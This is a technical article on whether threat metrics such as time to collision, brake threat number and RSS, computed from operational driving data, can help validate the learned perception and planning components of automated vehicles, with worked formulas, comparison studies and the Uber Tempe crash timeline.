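# Validating Machine-Learning Components of Automated Vehicles with Threat Metrics from Operational Data

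## What is being validated, and what has been proposed?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a supervising driver. Some of the software is made up of learned components, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers fit the behaviour of these components to data instead of writing rules. Before the system carries passengers, its maker has to validate it by showing that it is fit for its safety purpose. Verification is the narrower job of showing that a system matches its specification. Carmakers have long-established routines for validation and verification, but these don't suit learned components well.

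One proposed way around this problem is to use threat metrics, which measure how close a traffic situation is to a collision or to the point where nobody can prevent one. The best known is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users collide if both continue as assumed. Many threat metrics need only a short formula from physics, so they could in principle check a neural network without relying on another one. They would be computed from operational data, which vehicles record on public roads during field tests or customer use. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2024) suggest this approach in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, a supplement to their 2025 review of safety evidence.

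### One braking decision

Picture a car driving down a city street past a parked van. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van.

In the first stage, sensing, cameras record light, while radar and lidar send out radio waves and laser pulses and measure what comes back. Perception turns those measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed, such as a pedestrian 25 metres ahead walking towards the lane. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, which in this example means braking hard within the lane. Control turns the plan into brake pressure and keeps adjusting the pressure as the car slows.

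An early mistake affects every later stage. If perception leaves the pedestrian off the list (a missed detection), the car drives on even if prediction, planning and control all work flawlessly. The opposite error, a false detection, adds an object that does not exist. The car may then brake unnecessarily with another vehicle close behind.

Most of this chain is now learned, though control still relies on conventional engineering more than the other steps do. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, used to run many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turns green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It has since moved to fewer, larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and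 radar data into objects, and a learned decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. A separate onboard layer checks that trajectory before the car follows it.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. The same article points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in that standard being high. The two approaches also differ less than either camp suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo also trains its whole network end to end, passing error signals back through every module, but keeps the modules distinct.

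That separation matters for validation because engineers who know what objects are in a scene can compare them with the perception module's output and see what it missed. On a test track, somebody knows what the objects are, but nobody has recorded them for a million hours of ordinary traffic. Often the only record of those scenes is the output of production perception, the same software the car uses to drive.

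### Why learned components resist ordinary validation

Textbook testing starts from a specification, but nobody can write a complete one for perception. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with the difficulty of specifying that there is a car in an image. In practice, the training data serves as the specification, and it is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Formal methods can mathematically certify a network against some narrow classes of altered input, but they do not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing instead.

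The gaps often involve ordinary things. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), written at the supplier Bosch, gives the example of electric scooters. Many detection datasets contain none, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The car may then predict walking pace for someone moving several times as fast. This error occurs even though every part of the car is working, because the world changed after the engineers collected the data.

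Testing also provides less information about a neural network than about most machines, because engineers cannot safely infer how the network will behave between test points. A bridge that carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also carry 15. But Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that small changes to a learned component's input might produce large changes in its output. Abrecht and colleagues describe a sign detector that misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool the network that a human driver would hardly notice. Ten thousand correctly read stop signs are decent evidence that a detector will read similar signs, but much weaker evidence that it will read one with such a patch.

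Each new software version raises the question of how much of the earlier safety evidence still applies. Waymo describes a loop in which a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs of driverless cars, the company generates better alternatives and trains on them, and the improved software goes out to the fleet after simulation tests and a safety review. This is a sensible way to improve a driver, but each round produces software that has driven no public miles. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that even small changes in architecture or function can shift behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. Gyllenhammar and colleagues call the feasibility of field tests questionable for the same reason. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a literature review of continuous software delivery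 in automated driving by Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), found several problems that the field must still solve before fast releases can be safe.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

The main standard here is ISO 21448, which deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers dangers that arise even when a car works as its makers built it to, such as when it mistakes a scooter rider for a pedestrian. Its older companion, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems.

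Under the standard, as Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, the developer identifies hazardous behaviours of the vehicle and the conditions that trigger them, changes the design where necessary, and then tests against known scenarios and searches for unknown ones. Monitoring continues after release, partly to check whether the earlier estimate of the remaining risk was right.

The acceptance criterion is the level of risk below which the system counts as safe enough, for example a maximum collision rate. The validation target is the test result that the developer accepts as evidence that the system meets this criterion. In the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, the hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason, and the criterion is that this must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The human rate comes from traffic statistics, and the developer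 may add a safety factor. The developer must then work out how far the test vehicles have to drive.

Let A be the accepted rate of collisions per hour and T the hours of test driving. Assume that collisions follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate and never two at once. A system whose true rate is exactly A will have A × T collisions on average during the test, and the probability that it has none is

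e^(−A·T)

This is the chance that a borderline system passes a zero-collision test by luck. A worse system has a smaller chance. To keep the chance of a lucky pass at or below some small number α, the developer sets e^(−A·T) ≤ α and solves for T:

T ≥ −ln(α) / A

The confidence of the test is 1 − α. If the criterion is one collision per million hours and the developer wants 95 percent confidence, then α is 0.05, −ln(0.05) is 3.0, and the vehicles must drive 3 million hours without a collision. That would take one car driving day and night about 342 years, or a hundred cars almost three and a half years.

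The confidence level matters a good deal, and Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 does not prescribe one. Its example uses 67 percent, at which a system sitting right on the limit has a one-in-three chance of passing by luck. With the same criterion of one collision per million hours, 67 percent confidence takes 1.1 million hours and 99 percent takes 4.6 million, an increase by a factor of 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues print 4.6 for this step. That factor fits a starting confidence of 63 percent, where −ln(α) is almost exactly 1.)

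Good systems can also fail the zero-collision test. A system twice as safe as the criterion demands, with one collision per 2 million hours, would average 1.5 collisions over the 3 million hours of the 95 percent test, so it has only a 22 percent chance of passing. Even a system ten times safer than necessary fails about one time in four. After a collision, the developer cannot just add more test hours to lower the collision rate, because the extra chance to pass would let more bad systems through. Depending on how severe the collision was, the developer may have to modify the system and restart the test from zero.

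A single company with a large fleet can now accumulate 3 million hours of driving. Waymo had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is 10 million hours, over three times the requirement. But those hours are spread across many software versions, and the formula assumes one constant rate. For rarer harms, with a criterion of one event per 100 million hours, the test grows to 300 million hours, or 6 billion miles at the same speed. A newcomer with a few dozen test cars cannot complete even the 3-million-hour test before launch.

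There is therefore much interest in shortcuts. One kind counts a more common event that precedes the harmful one, then multiplies the count by the probability that the first event leads to the second. Because the first event is frequent, this gives usable estimates much sooner. The weakness is that this probability may change with the software, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting a value obtained from an earlier system. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, offers another way to estimate rare events from frequent ones. Betschinske and colleagues found that every shortcut they examined had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace field tests.

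### The proposal, and how little of it there is

Gyllenhammar and Rodrigues de Campos work at Zenseact, a Swedish company. Törngren works at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, where Gyllenhammar also has a post. Their review rates methods for producing safety evidence against eight challenges, including the validation of black-box machine-learning components and the frequent release of new software. The proposal is in a passage on threat assessment in the supplement, which gives the reasons for ratings that the review itself does not explain.

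Gyllenhammar and colleagues make their proposal in two conditional sentences. If calculating a threat metric relies on a learned component, they write, the threat assessment will itself be difficult to validate. If it does not, using the metrics "might provide a means" to validate the system's learned components from operational data.

The paper says nothing more about the idea than that sentence. It names no particular learned component, does not say which metric would suit which job, reports no experiment, and does not explain how an engineer would judge a neural network from a set of threat values. It would be unfair to criticize the paper for this, since the sentence only fills one cell of a very large table. But the sentence is a conjecture, and it would be wrong to cite it as a method because no such method exists yet.

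The conjecture still has some appeal. According to the same passage, threat metrics give a quantitative assessment of risk however complex the driving system is, which makes them useful when the system is a black box. They can be used even with frequent releases, and trends in their values could inform development. The paper also describes the difficulty of accurately modelling uncertainty about the surroundings and about how other road users will react, which a metric has to take into account.

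Waymo uses a learned model, the Critic, to flag poor driving in its logs. The Critic works on operational data at enormous scale and may be an excellent way to find things to improve. It is weaker as independent evidence, because Waymo builds it from the same foundation model as the software that drives the car, and a blind spot in the shared model could appear in both. The onboard layer that checks trajectories raises a similar question. Waymo credits its structured representations, such as objects, with making safety checks possible while the car drives, but a learned encoder produces those objects. Checking the planned path against the object list cannot reveal a collision with a pedestrian who is not on the list.

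*Collection of research gaps* (2024), a companion table to the review, lists several unsolved problems. For operational data, the gap is a lack of appropriate leading metrics with a connection to safety. A leading metric gives warning before harm occurs, as a threat metric is supposed to do. For dynamic risk assessment, where the car estimates its own risk as it drives, the open question is how to derive quantitative risk metrics for learned components at all. The table also lists test results that do not allow interpolation, and the question of how to fit field tests into rapid release cycles. Several of these gaps bear directly on the conjecture.

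Their next paper on the subject, *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, presented at a workshop in 2025, did not close these gaps. It describes threat metrics as a promising way for the car to build awareness of its current situation, which is a different task from judging a neural network afterwards. It adds that such approaches consider only the external situation and do not assess what the car itself is still capable of. How to build a perception system that gives reliable estimates while relying on machine learning "remains an open research question".

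For the proposal to work, the metric must be meaningful, which requires high values to occur with real danger, and low values without it, often enough for the difference to show up in data. The metric must also be independent, meaning that its inputs and calculation do not depend on the learned component under test. A time to collision that uses distances from production perception fails this condition, because if perception misses a pedestrian, there is no distance to put into the formula. Finally, the metric must support valid conclusions about the component. A car may come within a metre of a pedestrian because the network detected the person late, because the planner braked late, or because the person ran out from behind a van without warning, and the threat value can be the same in all three cases.

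## How is a threat metric calculated?

Most threat metrics combine a few measurements, mainly positions and speeds, with an assumption about how the road users will move next. They give the time or distance left before a collision, or the braking needed to avoid one. For example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a straight road, 30 metres behind another car travelling at 15 m/s. In the formulas below, d is the gap between the bumpers, v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the lead car.

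### Time left

Time headway is how long the following car takes to reach the spot where the lead car is now:

headway = d / v₁ = 30 / 25 = 1.2 s

Headway does not predict a crash, because its formula leaves out the lead car's speed. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) relates headway to exposure, meaning how sensitive the car is to a sudden event ahead. Regulators in several countries use headway for driving advice and as a threshold for fines, according to the review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022).

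TTC does take the lead car's speed into account. It goes back to Hayward in 1972, as *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) recounts, and in its original form both road users simply carry on as they are. The gap then shrinks by v₁ − v₂ every second:

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂) = 30 / 10 = 3 s

Constant speed is a poor guess once the lead car starts to brake. A second version of TTC assumes that both cars keep their current acceleration. If b is the lead car's deceleration minus the following car's, the gap after t seconds is

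d − (v₁ − v₂)·t − ½·b·t²

and TTC is the smallest positive t at which this reaches zero. With the lead car braking at 2 m/s² and the following car not yet braking, the equation is 30 − 10t − t² = 0, and TTC falls from 3 seconds to 2.4.

### Braking and steering left

Three seconds is plenty for a car with good brakes and very little for a loaded truck on a wet road. Required deceleration gets closer to the difficulty of the situation. Seen from the lead car, the follower approaches at 10 m/s and has 30 metres in which to lose that speed. Anything that slows at a constant rate a from a speed u travels u² / (2a) before it stops, so setting that distance equal to the gap gives

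required deceleration = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d) = 100 / 60 = 1.67 m/s²

If the lead car is also braking, its deceleration is added to the requirement, so a lead car braking at 2 m/s² raises it to 3.67 m/s². (Westhofen and colleagues count braking as negative acceleration, so the plus sign they print between the two terms should be a minus. With the plus sign, the answer in the first case would be zero.) The sum works as long as the lead car is still moving when the gap is smallest. If the lead car stops sooner, the requirement has to be calculated separately.

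The brake threat number (BTN) is the required deceleration divided by the maximum deceleration the car can achieve. If the required deceleration is 1.67 m/s² and the car can achieve 8 m/s², BTN is 1.67 / 8 = 0.21, so the driver needs about a fifth of the available braking. If BTN is above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

The steer threat number (STN) is the equivalent metric for steering. Suppose both cars are 1.8 metres wide and centred in the lane. To get past, the follower must move sideways by half of each car's width, 1.8 metres in total, within the TTC of 3 seconds. Distance under constant acceleration is ½·a·t², so the required sideways acceleration is 2 × 1.8 / 3² = 0.4 m/s². If 8 m/s² is available, STN is 0.4 / 8 = 0.05.

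Steering may still avoid a crash that braking can't. If the same car is 20 metres behind one doing 5 m/s, it needs 10 m/s² of braking, so BTN is 1.25, but only 3.6 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so STN is 0.45. Human drivers rarely swerve at the last second, as Westhofen and colleagues point out, but an automated car might if it had room. Åsljung notes that simple metrics cover only one other road user at a time, which can understate the threat when a third vehicle blocks the way out.

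### A dangerous gap with a threat of zero

If both cars instead drive at 25 m/s, 10 metres apart, the gap is not closing, so TTC is infinite and required deceleration and BTN are both zero. But headway is only 0.4 seconds, which would frighten most people in the following car.

They would be right. Suppose both cars are travelling at the same speed with equally good brakes. The lead car brakes as hard as it can, and the follower does the same after a response time of ρ seconds. Both cars have the same braking distance, but the follower travels v₁ × ρ metres before it starts to brake. It avoids a collision only if that distance is no more than the gap d, so ρ must be no more than the headway, d / v₁. A follower that takes one second to respond therefore hits the lead car. BTN is zero until the lead car starts braking at 8 m/s², when it jumps to 1.

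The mathematics of the brake threat number (BTN) is correct, but it assumes that the lead car will continue its current motion, and the danger is that the car might not.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the opposite assumption. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, ask how large the gap must be for the rear car to avoid hitting the front car whatever happens, within stated limits. The front car brakes at its maximum rate b_max and stops after v₂² / (2·b_max) metres. The rear car spends the response time ρ accelerating at a_max, the worst thing it could do, and then brakes at b_min, the least braking it can be relied on to apply. The minimum safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances:

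d_min = v₁·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v₁ + a_max·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v₂² / (2·b_max)

A negative result counts as zero. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses one set of values: a response time of 0.75 s, acceleration of 3.8 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 7 m/s² for the front car. With these values, two cars at 25 m/s need a gap of 40 metres. A gap of 10 metres is far too short, so the formula flags this case, which TTC and BTN miss.

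RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is below d_min and the cars are also too close sideways. Without the sideways condition, every car in the next lane would trigger it. "Dangerous" is much weaker than "unavoidable", and it obliges the car to respond, for instance by braking. A separate formula covers cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the longitudinal rules for both directions of travel, provided the cars behave within the assumed limits. Westhofen and colleagues cite work showing that RSS leaves out some cases, including varying road surfaces, slopes and uncertainty in perception.

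### When paths cross

The single-lane formulas start to fail at junctions. A metric that treats two road users as moving points predicts a collision only when both would reach exactly the same spot at the same instant. This almost never happens, even in a close call, so TTC is infinite for most of the encounter. Giving each road user a realistic length and width helps. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, finds one-dimensional TTC suitable for following and recommends a two-dimensional version for crossing paths.

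Post-encroachment time (PET) avoids prediction altogether. An analyst marks the conflict area, the patch of road that both road users cross, and measures the time between the first one leaving it and the second one entering:

PET = entry time of the second − exit time of the first

Post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.8 seconds if a pedestrian leaves the shared patch of road 4.0 seconds into a recording and the car's bumper reaches it at 4.8 seconds. A PET of zero means that one arrives just as the other leaves. PET can also make a dangerous encounter look safe, for example when a car makes an emergency stop and then waits three seconds for the pedestrian to move on.

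| Metric | Inputs | Assumed motion | Critical value | 25 behind 15 m/s, 30 m gap | Both at 25 m/s, 10 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Gap, own speed | Follower keeps its speed | 0 s: contact | 1.2 s | 0.4 s |
| TTC | Gap, both speeds, optionally accelerations | Both keep their speed or acceleration | 0 s: collision | 3 s | Infinite |
| Required deceleration | As for TTC | Follower brakes evenly, lead car carries on | More than the brakes can deliver | 1.67 m/s² | 0 |
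| BTN | As above, plus available braking | As above | Above 1: braking cannot avoid it | 0.21 | 0 |
| STN | TTC, sideways positions and speeds, widths, available sideways acceleration | Follower swerves evenly, lead car carries on | Above 1: steering cannot avoid it | 0.05 | 0 |
| PET | Recorded paths, conflict area | None | 0 s: no time between them | Needs a recording | Needs a recording |
| RSS distance | Gap, both speeds, four set values | Lead car brakes hard, follower responds late | Gap below the minimum: dangerous | Minimum 68 m | Minimum 40 m |

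### Closeness to what, and in which future?

TTC measures the time left until impact, while BTN measures how close the car is to an earlier point, after which braking can no longer prevent the collision. In the first example, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to lose its 10 m/s of closing speed. The gap shrinks to that distance in about 2.4 seconds, which engineers call the time to brake, so the last chance to brake comes 0.6 seconds before the predicted collision. The distinction matters for statistics as well as for emergency braking, since Åsljung found that a metric tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable worked best for estimating collision rates.

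Metrics also differ in when they are calculated. TTC, BTN and RSS are predictive, since they use what is known at one moment and assume how the road users will move next. A car needs predictive metrics on board because it has to act before the outcome is known. PET is retrospective, calculated afterwards from how the road users moved. Anyone working with recordings can use either kind, and can make a predictive metric such as BTN retrospective by replacing the other car's assumed motion with its recorded motion.

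A retrospective calculation avoids prediction error, but its result depends partly on luck. In the earlier example of two cars 10 metres apart, it shows how little room there was if the lead car brakes hard a second later. If the lead car never brakes, it shows no threat, although the follower drove just as badly. Predictive metrics that assume steady motion also miss the danger in this second case. Headway and RSS detect it because neither depends on the lead car actually braking.

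The metrics described so far assume a single future, but others consider many. The most cautious is worst-case TTC, the shortest time to collision over every movement the two road users could physically make. It rarely misses a danger but raises many alarms. A Monte Carlo method draws random combinations of steering, braking and acceleration, gives more weight to plausible ones, and calculates where each road user ends up. If the futures that end in a collision make up 2 percent of the total weight, the estimated collision probability is 2 percent. Reachable-set methods calculate the whole region each road user could reach within a few seconds. A stochastic version divides each region into cells, assigns each cell a probability, and adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which the road users overlap.

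A probability of collision is easier to interpret than a TTC of 3 seconds, but calculating it requires an estimate of how likely each manoeuvre is, which usually comes from data. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, a dissertation from Delft, presents a data-driven method called PRISMA for deriving such probability metrics for different types of scenario. This is a sensible way to get realistic numbers, though fitting a metric to data means that the metric itself involves learning.

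### The numbers someone has to choose

The simpler formulas contain nothing learned, but they still contain assumptions, some of which have a large effect on the result.

Available braking is the clearest example. Singh and colleagues collected values used to calculate BTN and found 9.82 m/s² in the original proposal and 6 m/s² in another source. From recordings of German highway traffic, they derived 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for trucks. In the first example, where the follower needs 1.67 m/s², BTN ranges from 0.17 to 0.52 across these values. If a situation requires 5 m/s², BTN is 0.51 with the highest value and 1.56 with the lowest, so whether the crash counts as avoidable depends only on which value is chosen.

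Some of that spread is real, since trucks brake less well than cars. Drivers on a highway also seldom use all the braking they have, so a maximum observed in ordinary traffic may reflect their habits more than the grip of their tyres. The available deceleration also depends on road friction and is roughly the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s². A coefficient of 0.7 gives 6.9 m/s². On ice, with a coefficient around 0.1, the available deceleration is about 1 m/s², which raises the BTN of the mild first example to 1.7. The positions and speeds are the same as before, so a formula cannot detect the ice from them.

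RSS depends on its parameters even more. Besides the set used above, Singh and colleagues list two sets calibrated to everyday driving data by different methods. One has a response time of 1.924 seconds and the other 0.117 seconds. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the formula gives a minimum gap of 101 metres with the first set and 5.2 metres with the second, so a 10-metre gap would count as safe under the second set.

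A threat metric also needs a threshold at which a value counts as alarming. Published studies use TTC limits of 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds. For time to brake, Westhofen and colleagues list limits of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 second for different purposes. They warn that a limit suited to choosing an emergency manoeuvre may be unfit for searching a large database because it would miss too much. An engineer who wants to use a threat metric as evidence has to choose these numbers before looking at the results, and give reasons for them.

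### Do the metrics agree?

Singh and colleagues tested this with 33 metrics in 51 variants, all applied to one vehicle following another on a straight road, which is about the easiest situation there is. They used two datasets, HighD and VICE. HighD contains ordinary driving on German highways, with no collisions. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, compiled VICE from closed-course tests at the separate Transportation Research Center. VICE has 1,366 car-following incidents, 117 of them with a collision.

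The metrics have different units, so the study compared their rankings. Given any two moments in the data, a metric rates one as riskier or both as equal. The agreement index is the share of these pairs that two metrics rate the same way. For metrics that only sort moments into safe and unsafe, it is the share of moments sorted the same way. The index ranges from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It averaged 0.650 over all comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.262. Ordinary TTC and the version with constant acceleration had an index of 0.67 on the highway data, even though they differ in only one assumption.

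For metrics with a numerical value at each moment, the average agreement on the highway data was 0.516, about what two unrelated rankings without ties would reach. This low agreement matters less because most of the highway data is uneventful, and there is little need to rank uneventful moments against each other. The gap was more than 20 metres in over 90 percent of moments, and the follower was closing in at more than 2 m/s in only 11 percent.

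Agreement was much higher, at 0.924, for safe-or-unsafe metrics on the crash-heavy VICE data. That figure somewhat overstates their consistency, because most of these metrics flagged fewer than a fifth of the moments for any car, and metrics that seldom raise a flag will often agree by chance. They also disagreed about which car was worst. A TTC limit of 3 seconds flagged Car 5 most often, while all three versions of RSS most often flagged Car 7, which also had the highest collision rate. A manufacturer comparing two software versions could likewise find that the metrics disagree about which is worse.

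Metrics that agree with each other could still all be wrong. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared three metrics with something closer to the truth, which was whether the car could still have avoided a collision. For each moment of a logged trip, an optimisation program used the recorded future paths of all other vehicles to search for any path that would have got the car out safely, within the limits of its tyres. If there was none, a collision was already unavoidable, and a good metric should have raised an alarm by then.

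The tests covered three metrics: time-to-collision (TTC), a criticality metric from the German PEGASUS project, and MPrISM, a metric from NHTSA. The PEGASUS metric measures how demanding the car's best evasive path is, assuming everyone else keeps their speed and heading. MPrISM assumes that one other vehicle acts as dangerously as it can while the car responds as well as it can. The tests used 5,050 simulated highway trips of 400 metres each, 50 of which ended in a crash. A further demonstration used one real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

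MPrISM caught the largest share of dangerous moments but generally raised more false alarms than the other two metrics. The PEGASUS metric caught more than TTC at similar precision, the share of alarms that were justified. In one crash, another car cut in from the next lane. TTC gave no alarm because that car was not yet in the same lane and so did not count as the car ahead. The PEGASUS metric missed the danger because the car cut in more sharply than a constant heading implied. MPrISM did raise an alarm, but it also raised one during a harmless overtaking manoeuvre because the car being overtaken could in theory have swerved. In a different crash, all three metrics failed. MPrISM failed there because it represents each vehicle as a single circle.

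Yan and colleagues counted any alarm on a trip without a collision as false because near-collisions are hard to define objectively. This rule is reasonable for a warning system, but it limits what the test shows about a metric's value for validation. Someone searching operational data for near-collisions wants alarms on collision-free trips, so a metric with poor precision in this test could still be useful.

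Less guidance is available for intersections. Westhofen and colleagues narrowed 43 metrics to 14 for one task, finding critical versions of an unprotected left turn in simulation. They eliminated TTC and time to brake because a simple motion model may not predict a collision for long enough. The 14 they kept include BTN, STN, PET and three collision probabilities. It is not obvious why they kept BTN, because the required deceleration it uses is also zero when the model predicts no collision. They selected the metrics by expert judgement and report that they found no evidence in the literature for many of the properties they rated.

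### Pedestrians and cyclists

Metrics designed for vehicles handle pedestrians badly because a pedestrian can suddenly stop or turn around, whereas a car at 50 km/h cannot turn around within a second. Pedestrians are also hard to see behind parked cars and trucks, and some metrics are meant to account for the time this loses. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), a virtual-reality study, describes "improved time advantage", which compares when the pedestrian and the vehicle will arrive at the crossing point and includes a minimum safety time.

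Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, instead assume very little about where the pedestrian will go. They draw a rounded zone around the pedestrian, shifted slightly forward, that covers everywhere the pedestrian could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s. The car also has a zone, shaped by its speed and how sharply it can steer. If the zones overlap, the pedestrian is critical, meaning the car's perception must not miss them. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance is critical even if the zones don't overlap.

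They tested it on DeepAccident, a synthetic dataset, using 161,744 frames. For pedestrians, TTC with a 3-second limit was almost always right when it flagged someone, with a precision of 0.99, but it found only 3 percent of the critical ones. RSS found 28 percent with a precision of 0.61. The new metric found 45 percent with a precision of 0.96, which is a clear improvement and still leaves out more than half. (The paper gives a combined F1 score of 0.57, though these two figures work out at 0.61.)

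The comparison may favour the new metric. No standard definition of "critical" exists, so the authors made two sets of labels themselves. One combines TTC, RSS and a third existing metric. The other marks a pedestrian as critical if the circle of positions the pedestrian could reach meets the car's path. This criterion is very close to the rule under test.

The same paper also presents statistical models that predict criticality for every type of road user. The best, a random forest, reached an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.35 for RSS. The authors chose the decision threshold that gave the best score on the test data, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The gap is still large, but a random forest is itself a learned component.

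## What does a threat value reveal about a learned component?

A car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary car in its lane. Its brake threat number (BTN) is 0.49 at 80 metres and 0.87 at 45 metres. At 39 metres the BTN reaches 1, which means the car needs all its available braking to avoid a collision.

If production perception misses the stationary car, its object list contains nothing to brake for, so a BTN calculated from that list is zero at 80, 45 and 39 metres. An engineer who searches the logs for high threat values will find none, even though the drive ends in a crash.

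Other perception errors affect BTN just as directly. A false detection 45 metres ahead gives a BTN of 0.87 on an empty road. If perception finds the stationary car at 80 metres but reports it as driving away at 5 m/s, BTN is 0.31 instead of 0.49. The formula contains nothing learned, but its inputs come from a neural network, so using BTN to validate that network can be circular, a problem the proposal by Gyllenhammar and colleagues has to avoid.

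### Comparing two threat values

If the distances and speeds came from a source independent of production perception, BTN would rise from 0.49 to 1 regardless of what was on the object list. That removes the circularity, but a high value can still have many causes.

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, not counting the fatal one described below, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. A threat metric would probably have been high before most of these, even if the test car's perception was working correctly. Perception errors may have contributed to some, since a car that brakes for an object that isn't there is more likely to be hit from behind, but the count does not separate those cases from ones caused by inattentive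 drivers.

A low value is just as ambiguous. If perception misses the car ahead while that car is pulling away, BTN is zero and no crash follows. In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), a hazard that perception overlooks may resolve itself, and a hazard that it detects in time may still end in a crash, for instance when another vehicle cuts in too closely.

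It is more informative to calculate the metric twice for the same moment, once from the independent measurements and once from the production object list.

| | Production threat high | Production threat low |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent threat high** | Real danger that perception registered; the cause may be the planner or another road user | Probable missed detection, or an error that makes the situation look safer than it is |
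| **Independent threat low** | Probable false detection, or an error that makes the situation look more dangerous than it is | Nothing urgent, a harmless error, or a failure of both measurements |

At 45 metres from the stationary car, the independent value is 0.87 and the production value is zero. This gap is better evidence about perception than either value alone, because it doesn't depend on who caused the situation. If another driver cuts in and perception works, both values rise together, and there is no reason to suspect the network.

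How long the two threat values disagree also matters. If perception detects the stationary car at 45 metres when it should have detected it at 80, the values differ for 1.4 seconds and then match. A log that keeps only the highest value from each drive would not show this late detection.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, have a formula for the dangerous kind of disagreement. They count an error when

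perceived distance > RSS minimum distance > real distance

so that the car treats a gap as safe when it is not. A missed object counts as infinitely far away. With the 40-metre minimum from the earlier example of two cars at 25 m/s, a real gap of 30 metres that perception reports as 45 counts as an error. A real gap of 60 metres reported as 100 does not, although the measurement is much further off, because the car is right to consider itself safe either way.

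A disagreement between the two measurements does not show which one is wrong. The independent sensor may have failed or detected a bridge overhead. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because fog could impair both measurements at once.

### Independent of what?

Whether a metric is independent depends on the component under test. The production object list is no use for judging perception, but it can be a good input for judging the planner if perception has been validated separately, because the planner is meant to respond to that list. If BTN calculated from the list reaches 0.9 and the planner maintains the vehicle's speed, that counts against the planner.

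The same goes for a learned predictor. A constant-speed formula does not use the predictor's output, so it can check the predictor, but only roughly, because people do not walk at constant speed. An end-to-end network may produce no object list, in which case checking it requires an outside measurement.

Oboril and colleagues leave planning errors out of their model because RSS can keep a planner safe, though they note that this holds only if perception is free of errors. Leaving out planning errors is reasonable when the object list is correct. But the model also omits planning errors that coincide with a wrong list, and the worst crashes may come from these.

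### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report has a detailed timeline of what the system registered. The last column below adds a simple BTN, which assumes that 8 m/s² of braking is available and that she is in the car's path. The distance at 3.9 seconds, 243 feet (74 metres), comes from the report, and the other distances are rough estimates from the recorded speeds.

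| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted position | BTN if in path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path | 0.2 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Travelling along the next lane | 0.3 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | 1.1 |

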